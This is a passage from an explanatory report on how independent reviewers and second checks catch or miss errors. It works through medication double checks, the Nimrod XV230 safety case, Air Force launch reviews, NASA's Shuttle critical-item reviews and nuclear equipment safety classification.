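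Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1 percent, got a complete and independent one. Another 3,296, or 92.5 percent, got a complete double check in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. Among the doses that required a double check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with one as without, but the range of uncertainty, 0.65 to 1.21, includes no effect.

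There were too few independent checks to study, so this result is weak evidence about them. It is a fairly good test of a rule requiring two signatures on a busy ward, where the benefit was too small to detect. For the other 1,577 doses, policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Nurses may check more attentively when they have a reason to, but those who ask for an unrequired check may also be more careful in general.

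Double-checking did better in an experiment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency with two planted errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a wrong vial. Nurses checking alone caught the wrong dose 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those who double-checked. For the wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 percent.

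If two nurses each have a 9 percent chance of catching an error and work independently, at least one will catch it about 17 percent of the time. For the vial, the figure is 79 percent. The double-checking nurses therefore did at least as well as independence would predict, possibly because talking through a dose helps two people notice things neither would notice alone. The numbers are small, though, and for the wrong dose the uncertainty range again includes no effect. People in a simulation also know somebody is watching, which may remove the inattention that causes problems on the ward.

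*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, found too little evidence to conclude that double checking reduces errors or harm. Together, these studies suggest that a second person can catch many errors, but that requiring one doesn't reliably achieve this.

### Can a second checker make the first one careless?

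The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can make an organisation less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he discussed proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gave three reasons why this might reduce security. An extra guard may cause a failure that defeats the other guards too, for example by working for the attackers. Each guard may shirk because others are on duty. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which offsets the added safety.

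All three can apply to reviewers. Shirking is the easiest to examine with the handbook's formulas, because it raises *N* for both checkers. Suppose a single checker misses 10 percent of errors, and a second checker of the same ability is added. The pair does worse than the single checker only if shirking pushes their joint miss rate above 10 percent. For that to happen, each would have to miss 32 percent of errors with no dependence between them, 27 percent with moderate dependence, or 17 percent with high dependence.

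Sagan's warning is therefore most serious when the reviewers are not very independent to begin with. If they share a manager, a data set and a draft, a modest loss of care by each could leave the organisation worse off than it would be with a single reviewer who knew that nobody else would look. Independent reviewers can both become much less careful before adding the second does more harm than good.

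Landau (1969) argued the opposite in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, saying that overlapping offices can make a government more reliable than any of its parts, much as spare components do for a machine. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, a study of US aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described crews in which many people monitor the same landing and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. This is evidence that overlapping checks do not always make people careless. But those sailors watch the aircraft itself and can act immediately, while someone signing a safety document usually sees only what the author has written. The two sides differ mainly over how often organisations keep people alert when others share the job, since Sagan did not claim that redundancy always fails.

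His third mechanism can operate however careful the checkers are. A manager who believes three bodies have examined a hazard may accept a thinner safety margin than one who knows only a single engineer has. If the three checks were really one, the manager has reduced the margin without gaining any extra scrutiny.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people aboard. The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air. In about 1969, 1979 and 1989, the manufacturer had introduced the flaws that made this possible.

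The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case that should have exposed them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. New regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which included identifying and assessing the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

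The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the hot duct hazard, H73, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

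The ministry's exact instructions to QinetiQ are unclear, which was part of the problem. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Haddon-Cave nevertheless held that QinetiQ's position obliged it to check that BAE Systems had assessed the risks appropriately and had included evidence that they were being reduced. QinetiQ should also have read BAE's reports and asked intelligent questions at the meetings, but it sent someone without an adequate briefing.

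QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team, which had not read them carefully either, also signed and then had to deal with the remaining hazards. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", which the Review considered plainly wrong. Even with three organisations involved, a hazard that could destroy the aircraft went from having no class to having one that was too low.

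QinetiQ's signature did not reduce the chance of a missed error, because a reviewer who hasn't read the work can only repeat its author's conclusion, which the handbook calls complete dependence. The three were well separated on paper, and if each had independently missed 10 percent of errors, only one error in a thousand would have got past all of them. The signature may also have done harm by reassuring the ministry, as Sagan would expect, although the project team had its own duty to read the reports.

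Most of those involved, across the organisations, also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. A conscientious reader at QinetiQ might have assumed the same and signed anyway. Haddon-Cave was confident that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He was judging with hindsight, but someone who read the reports could at least have asked why so many hazards had not been classified.

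At first, the companies neither accepted nor contested these findings in any detail. In statements quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*, BAE Systems said nobody would ever determine the cause conclusively, and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report. Most of the wreckage had indeed disappeared, but British and American accident investigators had confirmed the main conclusions of the air force's own inquiry, and the criticism of the sign-off does not depend on where the fuel came from.

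London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose products caused a food-poisoning outbreak. His written safety plan gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat and omitted the bought-in products whose handling caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the business had no stake in it but did not notice these faults, so financial and managerial independence was not enough.

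According to Haddon-Cave (2009), the *Nimrod Review* made 84 recommendations, and the government had accepted 80 of them by December 2009. The recommendations included a new airworthiness authority, independent of the people who run and equip the aircraft, and changes to the three-way relationship between the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ. Safety cases would be brought back in-house, made shorter and easier to understand, and renamed "Risk Cases". These changes would move the analysis closer to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rely on the regulator for independence instead.

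Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, warned that compliance and consensus can both give false comfort. He criticised audits that examine only whether people followed the process, and said he believed in "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". The ministry created the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. On the twentieth anniversary of the crash, the ministry's equipment organisation, DE&S, published *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, in which it described independent scrutiny as embedded in its own daily work but gave no figures. One of its directors added that it faced "significant resource challenges", and cuts had been among the pressures on the project team before 2006.

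### Reviewers who examined the rockets

American military space launches are a more encouraging case. In the 1980s the US Air Force required an independent team to review every booster rocket and many satellites. These teams were large and temporary, and often delivered their results so late that fixing problems was expensive. The Air Force largely abolished them in the mid-1990s to save money. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, kept its own reviews and formed a permanent team in 1997. After several failures involving Titan IV rockets, the Air Force asked that team to review its remaining Titan IV launches. In 2001 it set up its own permanent team, with an annual budget and direct access to the Air Force's space commander.

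The Air Force team usually began work on a rocket a year before launch and on a satellite two years before. Its members looked at the hardware, the drawings and the test records, and found things that the manufacturers had missed or accepted:

- Workers had dropped a motor nozzle off a pallet and later installed it. The analysis that justified using it did not account for the shock of the fall.
- The lining of another nozzle contained tape from two sources, whose mechanical properties differed by as much as a factor of two. Nobody had analysed the effect, and the motor had to be set aside.
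- A reviewer found a broken connection in a satellite instrument by studying the circuit diagrams, then went to the factory and reproduced the fault by pressing on the suspect part.

The National Reconnaissance Office's team had similar successes. It noticed in assembly photographs that a bundle of wires might rub against a structure, a problem that had contributed to an earlier rocket failure. It also questioned the size of defect that a manufacturer allowed in certain composite parts. After more tests, the manufacturer cut the limit for most of those parts to a quarter of what it had been.

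These stories come from the reviewers themselves. The non-profit engineering corporation that supplied the teams' technical leaders published the account, which ends with an appeal to keep funding the teams. It leaves out what the teams missed and how many of their warnings proved unnecessary. It cites an unprecedented run of successful launches between 2001 and 2007, but the Air Force was also moving to new rockets in those years, so the reviews may be only part of the reason. The individual finds are stronger evidence, because in several cases the manufacturer changed the hardware after seeing the problem, though no one knows whether any of those launches would otherwise have failed.

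The launch teams were in some ways less separate from the work than QinetiQ was, because they included contractors' staff and the National Reconnaissance Office's reviewers worked alongside the manufacturers every day. Their main protection was that they judged technical risk without regard to cost or schedule and reported to someone other than the manufacturer. They could also have an effect without a veto. When one motor had no clear link to a tested design, the team examined 11 sets of motors and gave the launch a higher risk rating. The launch went ahead and succeeded.

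### What makes a signature informative

How much a second signature adds depends on how often the reviewer would sign a wrong classification. Suppose 100 classifications have passed a first check and 10 of them are wrong. A second reviewer who signs all 90 correct ones and misses 10 percent of the wrong ones will sign 91, of which one is wrong. If the second review depends heavily on the first, and the reviewer misses 55 percent of the wrong ones, about 6 percent of the signed classifications are wrong. If it depends completely on the first, the reviewer signs all 100, and 10 percent are still wrong.

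A signature can mean several things. British defence projects have distinguished between agreeing that a safety document is a fair account as far as the signer knows, endorsing it as meeting policy and good practice, and authorising its release. None of these requires the signer to have repeated any of the analysis. Someone who relies on the signature needs to know which meaning applies and what the signer read.

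Reviewers can reduce dependence most directly by doing their own analysis before seeing the project's. For a safety class, they could write down the failure modes they expect and the class they would assign before opening the file. This takes far less time than a second full analysis and prevents the problem that Westbrook and colleagues saw in more than nine out of ten checks. It could also have helped with the Nimrod, since an engineer asked to list the ways a fuel leak could start a fire would probably have thought of a very hot duct nearby.

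Reviewers also need to see the original records. The launch teams found the dropped nozzle and the loose wires in records and photographs, and a summary might well have left them out. At the Nimrod handover meetings, the people who had left the hazards open also described the state of the work. A reviewer who can choose which records to read is harder to mislead, whether by accident or on purpose.

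Reviewers need paid hours to read the material, and they need to report their findings while the project can still act on them. The Air Force's temporary teams of the 1980s had expertise but often reported too late, when a delay would have cost the most. A reviewer in that position knows how much an objection will cost and may set a higher standard for raising one.

The form should also have room for disagreement. If a panel reports only its consensus, a decision-maker can't tell whether five people reached the same answer separately or four of them followed the first. Recording dissent preserves that information even when the majority wins, and lets others check later who was right. It may also expose the dissenter to pressure, so it works best when the reviewer's career doesn't depend on the project. If a reviewer has never objected to anything, the signatures alone can't show whether all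 the work was good.

An organisation can test this by planting known errors in practice files and using Yang and Park's method to estimate the dependence between its reviewers. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 planted errors, and the second then misses 4 of those 10 but misses only 10 percent of errors when tested alone. If the two were independent, the second reviewer would miss about one of the 10. The formula gives *a* = (4 − 1) / (10 × 0.9), or 33 percent, which is between the handbook's moderate and high levels of dependence. With so few errors the estimate would be rough, and reviewers who suspected a test might read more carefully than usual. But the test would cost little to run, and the organisation would have an estimate of dependence instead of having to assume its reviewers are independent.

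## What happened when the Space Shuttle's critical items were classified a second time?

In 1982 NASA moved a joint in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets into its strictest safety class but kept flying the Shuttle. The joint failed in January 1986, destroying Challenger. NASA then reviewed every critical item on the vehicle again and paid outside contractors to repeat the analysis independently.

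### The booster joint

Each Shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made from steel segments stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second in case the first failed. On 24 November 1980 NASA put the joint on the critical items list as Criticality 1R, where the R meant it had a backup.

The engineers who wrote the entry already had doubts about that backup. In a 1977 test the joint had bent open under pressure, not closed as Thiokol expected. They noted in the entry that the second ring lost its squeeze once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum, and that nobody knew whether it would seal again if the first ring failed after that. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) asked the Shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich,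 about this wording, and he said he would call the joint Criticality 1.

Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, had recommended a redesign in October 1977. He also drafted two protest memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1 on 17 December, five years after the test that had pointed to the change.

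Programme rules required almost every subsystem to survive a single failure, so a Criticality 1 joint needed either a new design or a waiver. On 1 December, before the class changed, Thiokol engineer Howard McIntosh had written the case for keeping the existing design. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager, obtained written agreement from some offices at Johnson Space Center and telephoned Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project. Lunney then approved the new class without convening the Program Requirements Control Board, according to the Rogers Commission, although representatives of the board signed the waiver.

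L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, gave the waiver final approval on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth Shuttle flight. Aldrich and another manager connected the waiver to that launch, but Weeks denied any connection. Many people signed the waiver, but the company that made the joint supplied the case for flying, and the managers who approved the waiver were responsible for flying the Shuttle.

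### Why the stricter class did not stop the flights

The Shuttle flew 19 more times before Challenger's last launch on 28 January 1986, which killed all seven people aboard.

Most of the managers involved still believed that the second ring would work. Lunney told the Rogers Commission that he had expected two working seals except when the parts' dimensions all varied in the wrong direction, and Mulloy held a similar view. Neither the critical items list nor the waiver contained this qualification. In February 1985, after a cold-weather flight on which hot gas had got past the first ring, the review at headquarters accepted the damage because of "limited exposure time and redundancy", although the joint had been officially classified as having no redundancy more than two years earlier.

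Many records were also wrong. Thiokol and Marshall staff kept writing 1R on most of their problem reports, and the tracking system at Marshall still listed the joint as 1R on 7 March 1986, five weeks after the accident. The Rogers Commission found that the step-by-step instructions for technicians at Kennedy Space Center did not show the criticality of the parts they were handling. A technician could therefore have worked on the joint without knowing its class had changed.

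Correct records might not have been enough, though. Weeks knew the joint's class when he signed the waiver, and he later recalled that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. At a headquarters briefing in August 1985, the presenters described the joint's lack of a good second seal as the most critical problem, but still concluded that it was safe to continue flying. The class required someone to justify flying with the joint, but NASA could keep justifying it indefinitely without fixing the joint.

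Mulloy could also impose a launch constraint, a stronger measure that is supposed to prevent flights until engineers have solved a problem or shown that it will not recur. In June 1985 engineers found that the first ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, had never sealed on an April flight, and that gas had eroded the second. Mulloy imposed a constraint on that joint but then waived it for every later flight, as he had the authority to do, and senior programme managers apparently did not know it existed. He never imposed one on the joint between segments, although that joint was in a stricter class than the nozzle joint.

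NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to object. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware, so he had no managerial independence from the work he was checking. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch, when NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold weather.

Ray and his colleagues also had to prove their case while the Shuttle kept flying. Thiokol disputed Marshall's measurements of how far the joint opened, and the two eventually agreed to settle the matter with a "referee" test, which was not finished until after the accident.

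### The review after Challenger

NASA rescinded all the waivers for items whose failure could cause the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and required managers to submit them again. Each prime contractor reviewed its own failure analysis under new common instructions, and outside contractors checked the work. McDonnell Douglas did this for the orbiter, the winged craft that Rockwell had built to carry the crew. According to NASA, the outside contractors reported both to the manager of the part they were checking and to the director of the whole programme. The programme itself then decided on classes and waivers through its Program Requirements Control Board, which the director and his deputy chaired.

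A National Research Council committee audited the process for 14 months. It reported to NASA's Administrator and was therefore outside the programme's management, although NASA paid for the study. Its report, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), was favourable overall, but the committee worried that the many boards and panels encouraged a sense of "collective responsibility" in which individuals deferred to the process. It wanted the Administrator to name the person responsible for each final decision.

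Its main criticism concerned the justifications for keeping critical items. The design engineers responsible for an item usually wrote its justification and tended to collect evidence for keeping it. The December 1982 justification for the booster joint cited the absence of failures in ten flight motors and successful tests of 1,076 similar joints on the Titan III rocket. It omitted the differences between the two designs, the erosion of O-rings on both the Titan and the second Shuttle flight, and a failure in a burst test. Nobody updated it when later flights damaged more rings. The National Research Council committee found no independent, detailed assessment of such justifications, and expected NASA to keep relying on the justifications for waivers.

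This was a serious gap, because the booster joint was already correctly classified when it failed. Repeating the classification could find items in the wrong class, but it would not necessarily expose a weak argument for flying with a correctly classified item.

The committee also found that the failure analyses had little influence on most decisions about engineering changes after the accident. NASA had generally chosen its redesigns before the new analyses were ready. The new analyses did reveal failure modes that earlier analysts had missed or that past modifications had introduced, and NASA was dealing with some additional items before the next flight.

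### How the orbiter was analysed again

McDonnell Douglas called its work the Independent Orbiter Assessment. It began in June 1986 with 20 subsystems and added eight more in April 1987, which covered all the standard equipment on the orbiter. Hinsdale (1988), in *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Assessment Final Report*, describes how the teams worked:

1. They read NASA's and Rockwell's instructions for failure analysis and reported omissions and ambiguities.
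2. They broke each subsystem down into assemblies and components, using drawings, circuit diagrams and operating procedures.
3. They listed and classified each component's credible failure modes without relying on NASA's or Rockwell's results.
4. They compared their lists with NASA's revised ones and took any disagreement to the NASA manager of the subsystem. If that did not settle it, they could take it to the project manager and then to the control boards.

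The assessors avoided much of the dependence between checkers by doing their own analysis first, but they were not completely separate from the earlier work. They had to work in at least as much detail as the existing analyses, so they knew something about how those were organised. They also left out crew errors and wiring harnesses, and assumed that the flight software and manufactured parts matched their specifications. The National Research Council committee found that NASA's failure analyses ignored human error and software too, so comparing the two sets of analyses could not reveal failures of either kind.

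McDonnell Douglas was separate from Rockwell but less independent of NASA, because it worked under a NASA contract and took direction from the project office whose list it was checking. NASA ended the task early, in March 1988, when most of the disputes were still open. It later authorised the company to settle the ones about critical items.

The teams initially listed 10,735 failure modes and 4,513 potential critical items. They disagreed with NASA about critical items in 1,693 cases. NASA accepted the assessors' recommendation in 304 of these, or 18 percent, and the assessors withdrew the other 1,389. The proportions varied enormously between subsystems:

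| Subsystem | Disputes | NASA accepted | Assessors withdrew | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup flight system | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Nose wheel steering | 9 | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Spacesuit | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| Landing and braking | 51 | 24 | 27 | 47% |
| Communications and tracking | 294 | 101 | 193 | 34% |
| Main propulsion | 191 | 43 | 148 | 23% |
| Reaction control thrusters | 241 | 37 | 204 | 15% |
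| Robotic arm | 74 | 0 | 74 | 0% |
| Astronauts' jet backpack | 92 | 0 | 92 | 0% |
| Mechanical actuators | 310 | 0 | 310 | 0% |
| All 28 subsystems | 1,693 | 304 | 1,389 | 18% |

### Why 18 percent is not an error rate

The 18 percent acceptance rate applies only to disputes, and the two sides agreed about most items. The 304 accepted recommendations amount to about 7 percent of the 4,513 potential critical items that the assessors first identified. Neither percentage shows how often NASA or the assessors were wrong, because acceptance only means that NASA agreed.

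NASA and Rockwell were also revising the list while the assessors compared their work with it, so any mistake the two organizations corrected first would not have become a dispute. In other cases the revised documents arrived late and the assessors had to use old or unofficial ones. Swain and Compton (1988), in *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Assessment Interim Report*, described many of the disagreements still open that March as "paper" issues, caused by outdated documents or too little time to talk to NASA's managers.

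Many other disputes arose because the instructions did not clearly define what counted as a backup. One concerned a drain fitting on the orbiter's water supply and the cap that closed it. If both failed, the orbiter could lose the evaporator that used the water for cooling. The assessors considered no further failures and concluded that, at worst, the mission would be lost. Rockwell's analysts treated the radiators and the ammonia boilers as backups for the evaporator, assumed that they failed too, and concluded that the crew and vehicle would be lost.

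Rockwell was stricter than the assessors in that case and in others. In the interim comparison for main propulsion, NASA's list had 749 critical items and the assessors' had 711. Where the instructions were too unclear to settle a disagreement, the assessors accepted Rockwell's more severe class. The 1,389 withdrawals therefore include cases in which the assessors had wanted a less severe class as well as cases in which they had wanted a more severe one.

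The disputes were also not separate tests of the original analysis. Sixty-nine of the 74 disputes about the robotic arm depended on the same question, and if NASA had answered it differently, the overall acceptance rate would have been 22 percent instead of 18. All 92 disputes about the jet backpack count as withdrawn, although NASA had postponed its own review of the backpack and the assessors never completed theirs. Without the backpack, the arm and the mechanical actuators, the acceptance rate would be 25 percent.

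The share of recommendations that NASA accepted does not measure the quality of the manufacturer's work. Hinsdale reported that Hamilton Standard, which analysed the spacesuit, and Spar Aerospace, which analysed the arm, had both followed NASA's instructions. The assessors generally agreed with Hamilton Standard's analysis and had one major difficulty with Spar's. NASA nevertheless accepted 65 percent of the recommendations about the spacesuit and none about the arm.

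By September 1988, the assessors' list and NASA's each contained 3,848 critical items, and no disputes remained. Hinsdale concluded that NASA's documents were technically accurate and complete. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two sides negotiated it, and the assessors made most of the concessions.

### The autopilot button

The team examining nose wheel steering made the most important discovery. The orbiter's autopilot flew much of the descent, and the crew switched it off before landing. The team realised that if either of the two "Auto" buttons stuck in the closed position, the crew could not switch the autopilot off permanently, and the orbiter would try to land itself.

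An automatic landing required a microwave guidance system on the ground, without which the orbiter would miss the runway. NASA did not require this system for daytime landings, and it had not been available for four of the previous seven missions. A stuck button with no backup could therefore destroy the vehicle. This made the failure Criticality 1, but no earlier analysis had listed it. The control board directed Rockwell to add it to the list and to change the software so that the crew could bypass a stuck button.

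Finding this failure is the clearest benefit of the second analysis, since rechecking the existing entries would not have revealed it. The danger also depended on what equipment was working at the landing site, which someone looking only at the button's circuit could easily have overlooked. This one discovery does not show how many similar failures both groups missed, but it led to a change in the vehicle. Most of the disputes could count as accepted without such a change.

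### The robotic arm and the burden of proof

The orbiter's robotic arm moved satellites in and out of the cargo bay, sometimes with a spacewalking astronaut nearby. The assessors identified 69 failure modes that could make the arm move without a command and hit the orbiter, its cargo or the astronaut. NASA rated these failures 2/1R. The 2 was for the direct effect of the failure, and the 1R was for what could happen if the backups failed too. NASA counted as a backup the software that detected a malfunction and stopped the arm.

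The specification for that software allowed the arm to travel two feet before stopping. Normal work, such as picking up a satellite or putting one away, brought the arm within two feet of other objects, so it could hit something even if the software met its specification. In March 1988 Swain and Compton argued that neither the software nor the operator was certain to stop the arm in time, and recommended Criticality 1 for all 69 failures.

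A control board rejected the recommendation. The assessors discussed it again with the NASA manager responsible for the arm, then withdrew it because they could not prove that a Criticality 1 threat existed. NASA had some grounds for its position, since the arm might stop well short of two feet in practice and a collision would not necessarily kill anyone or cripple the orbiter. But the assessors had worked from drawings and documents, so they would have found it hard to settle a question that required measuring a moving arm.

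The standard of proof also conflicted with the purpose of the analysis. The Rogers Commission described NASA's method as always using the most adverse conditions and the most conservative assumptions. By that method, uncertainty about whether the arm would stop was a reason to choose the stricter class, and NASA should have had to show that it would stop. Instead, the existing class stood unless the assessors could disprove it. They also deferred to the existing class when Rockwell was the stricter side, so the process favoured the first classification whether it was stricter or more lenient.

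How much proof to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a disputed item really belongs in the top class, *H* the harm from leaving it in a lower one, and *W* the waste from upgrading it unnecessarily. Upgrading is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If wrongly leaving an item in a lower class is 99 times as bad as upgrading it unnecessarily, an upgrade is justified once *p* exceeds 1 percent. Requiring conclusive proof makes sense only if unnecessary upgrades are extremely expensive. NASA could instead have asked the assessors to describe a credible way the failure might cause a disaster, then asked the arm's engineers for test data to rule it out.

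The autopilot button met even the stricter standard because the assessors could trace on paper every step from the stuck switch to the missed runway. A standard that requires conclusive proof is easier to meet for dangers like this than for those that depend on an uncertain measurement, as the danger from the booster joint had.

### When too many items are critical

The assessors warned that unnecessary upgrades filled the list of critical items with less important failures, so the significant ones might not get enough attention from managers. Hinsdale recommended that NASA re-evaluate Rockwell's practice of combining unrelated failures, because it turned most of the items that would have been Criticality 2 or 3 into 1R or 2R.

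The National Research Council committee agreed. The new instructions and the complete re-evaluation had greatly increased the number of Criticality 1 and 1R items, and NASA formally treated them all equally. The committee thought this could reduce safety. A board that spent ten minutes on each of the orbiter's 3,848 critical items would have needed about 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. The boosters, main engines and external tank had their own lists.

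In the calculation above, *W* rises as the list gets longer, because each extra item takes attention from the others. This is a legitimate reason for managers to resist upgrades, but also a convenient one, since every upgrade means more work and another waiver to defend. If the items had been ranked by probability, as the committee proposed, senior managers could have concentrated on the most pressing ones and left the rest to lower-level managers.

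That would help only if the probabilities were sound. In 1983 senior managers considered the boosters one of their smaller worries, so a ranking based on their judgement would probably have placed the joint low. The committee wanted NASA to estimate probabilities statistically from test results and records of partial failures, such as the eroded rings. It also found that NASA had too few staff trained to do this.

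### Foam strikes before Columbia

The Shuttle's next fatal accident involved how NASA classified a recurring event. Foam insulation often broke off the external tank during launch and struck the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles and panels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that NASA had come to treat these strikes as damage to repair between flights, although the original design requirements did not permit such strikes.

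In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and hit one of the boosters. Managers decided not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them, before the next launch, to resolve the problem or formally justify flying with it. They asked for a study of the cause and launched two more missions before it was finished. On the second, in January 2003, foam broke through the leading edge of Columbia's left wing. The orbiter disintegrated on its return to Earth on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

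The booster joint was classified correctly when it failed, but the foam loss had been put in too low a category. In both cases, managers treated earlier flights that had survived the damage as evidence that the next one would too.

The Board also found that NASA had made "little to no progress" over two decades towards integrated, independent and detailed analyses of the risk to the Shuttle. In 1988 the National Research Council committee had recommended an integrated review with an independent evaluation of the justifications, so by the Board's account NASA had largely failed to follow that advice.

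### An independent technical authority

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the Shuttle. This body would own the failure analyses, decide which events counted as anomalies and have sole authority to grant waivers of technical standards. It would remain part of NASA but be managed separately from the Shuttle programme, with funding directly from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the managers who wanted to fly with the booster joint could not have approved their own waiver, and those who wanted to launch in late 2002 could not have decided for themselves that the foam loss was not an anomaly.

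A separate body can have this effect only if it has real power over the programme. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) includes the personal observations of seven members of the group that assessed NASA's response to the accident. They considered many of the improvements real, but found that independent reviewers still had trouble making the programme wait. NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent technical advice. One of its leaders, Ralph Roe, formally asked the programme to pause so that reviewers could evaluate its new computer models of debris and damage. The programme ignored the request, and the center and other organisations carried out limited reviews later.

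The seven members also criticized the cost of returning to flight. They estimated that NASA had spent two and a half years and at least $1.5 billion, and thought it was unclear what this had achieved. The figure covers the whole effort, so it is little help in judging whether a technical authority is worth its own cost. The members partly blamed NASA's decision to accept all of the Board's recommendations before assessing them against other known risks to the Shuttle. NASA required almost no proof from the Board, although it had earlier made the orbiter assessors prove their case about the robotic arm. The members thought better cost control might have left money to reduce dangers unrelated to the foam.

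They also saw staff finding ways around the waiver process. Critics had repeatedly faulted the programme for having too many waivers, and it had become reluctant to add more. When a review of the external tank in February 2005 left many items open, the tank project planned to record them in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said would remove the need for any waivers. An authority with the sole power to grant waivers would also need the power to look for unmet requirements itself, because staff may not request a waiver when they need one.

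## How do nuclear plants decide that equipment matters less to safety?

A US nuclear plant can get permission for a method of deciding which equipment matters less to safety, then use it to release thousands of items from strict requirements, whereas NASA's managers granted waivers one item at a time. Plants can do this under 10 CFR 50.69, the 2004 rule that allowed them to stop leak-testing small containment valves.

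The rule sorts equipment into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC) by whether it is safety-related and whether it performs a safety-significant function. A function is safety-significant if its loss could seriously reduce safety margins, increase risk or weaken defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one).

| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
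|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1: existing requirements stay | RISC-3: most special requirements no longer apply |
| **Non-safety-related** | RISC-2: the plant must make sure the item performs as the risk assessment assumes | RISC-4: no new requirements |

Most of the controversy concerns RISC-3. Safety-related equipment normally gets "special treatment", meaning requirements beyond ordinary industrial practice, such as extra documentation, testing and oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained when it issued the rule that many of these requirements arose from cases where neither direct testing nor routine operation could show that equipment would work in an accident. The Commission acknowledged that the "reasonable confidence" it requires for RISC-3 equipment is lower than the confidence it required before.

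### From a whole system to a class

Plants usually follow the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), written by the industry's trade association. A plant chooses which systems to classify and may pick those where it expects to save the most. It must then classify the whole system, because one valve may serve several functions and someone looking at the valve alone could miss some of them. The main steps are:

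1. Engineers list the system's functions and match its components to them.
2. Risk analysts judge how much each component matters for accidents that start inside the plant at full power, for fires, for earthquakes, for other external hazards such as tornadoes, and for periods when the reactor is shut down.
3. If a safety-related component appears unimportant, engineers check whether defence in depth depends on it.
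4. Analysts calculate what would happen to the plant's risk if all the low-significance components became less reliable together.
5. An Integrated Decision-making Panel reviews the results and approves the classes.

Only the first of the five sources of risk requires a probabilistic risk assessment. For the others, a plant may use a simpler screening analysis, but every item that the analysis relies on then counts as safety-significant. A plant with detailed models can therefore usually classify more equipment as less important to safety than a plant without them.

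A safety-related item stays in RISC-1 unless the plant can justify moving it to RISC-3. NASA reversed the burden of proof for the Shuttle's robotic arm, where the assessors had to show that the existing class was too low.

### Two measures of importance

Analysts use two numbers to judge how much a component matters in the risk model. Let *F* be the estimated frequency of core damage, *F*₀ the frequency if the component never failed, and *F*₁ the frequency if it had already failed.

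Fussell-Vesely importance = (*F* − *F*₀) / *F*

Risk achievement worth = *F*₁ / *F*

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves the component's failure. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component were out of action. Under the guide, a component is provisionally safety-significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. Analysts repeat these calculations for the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

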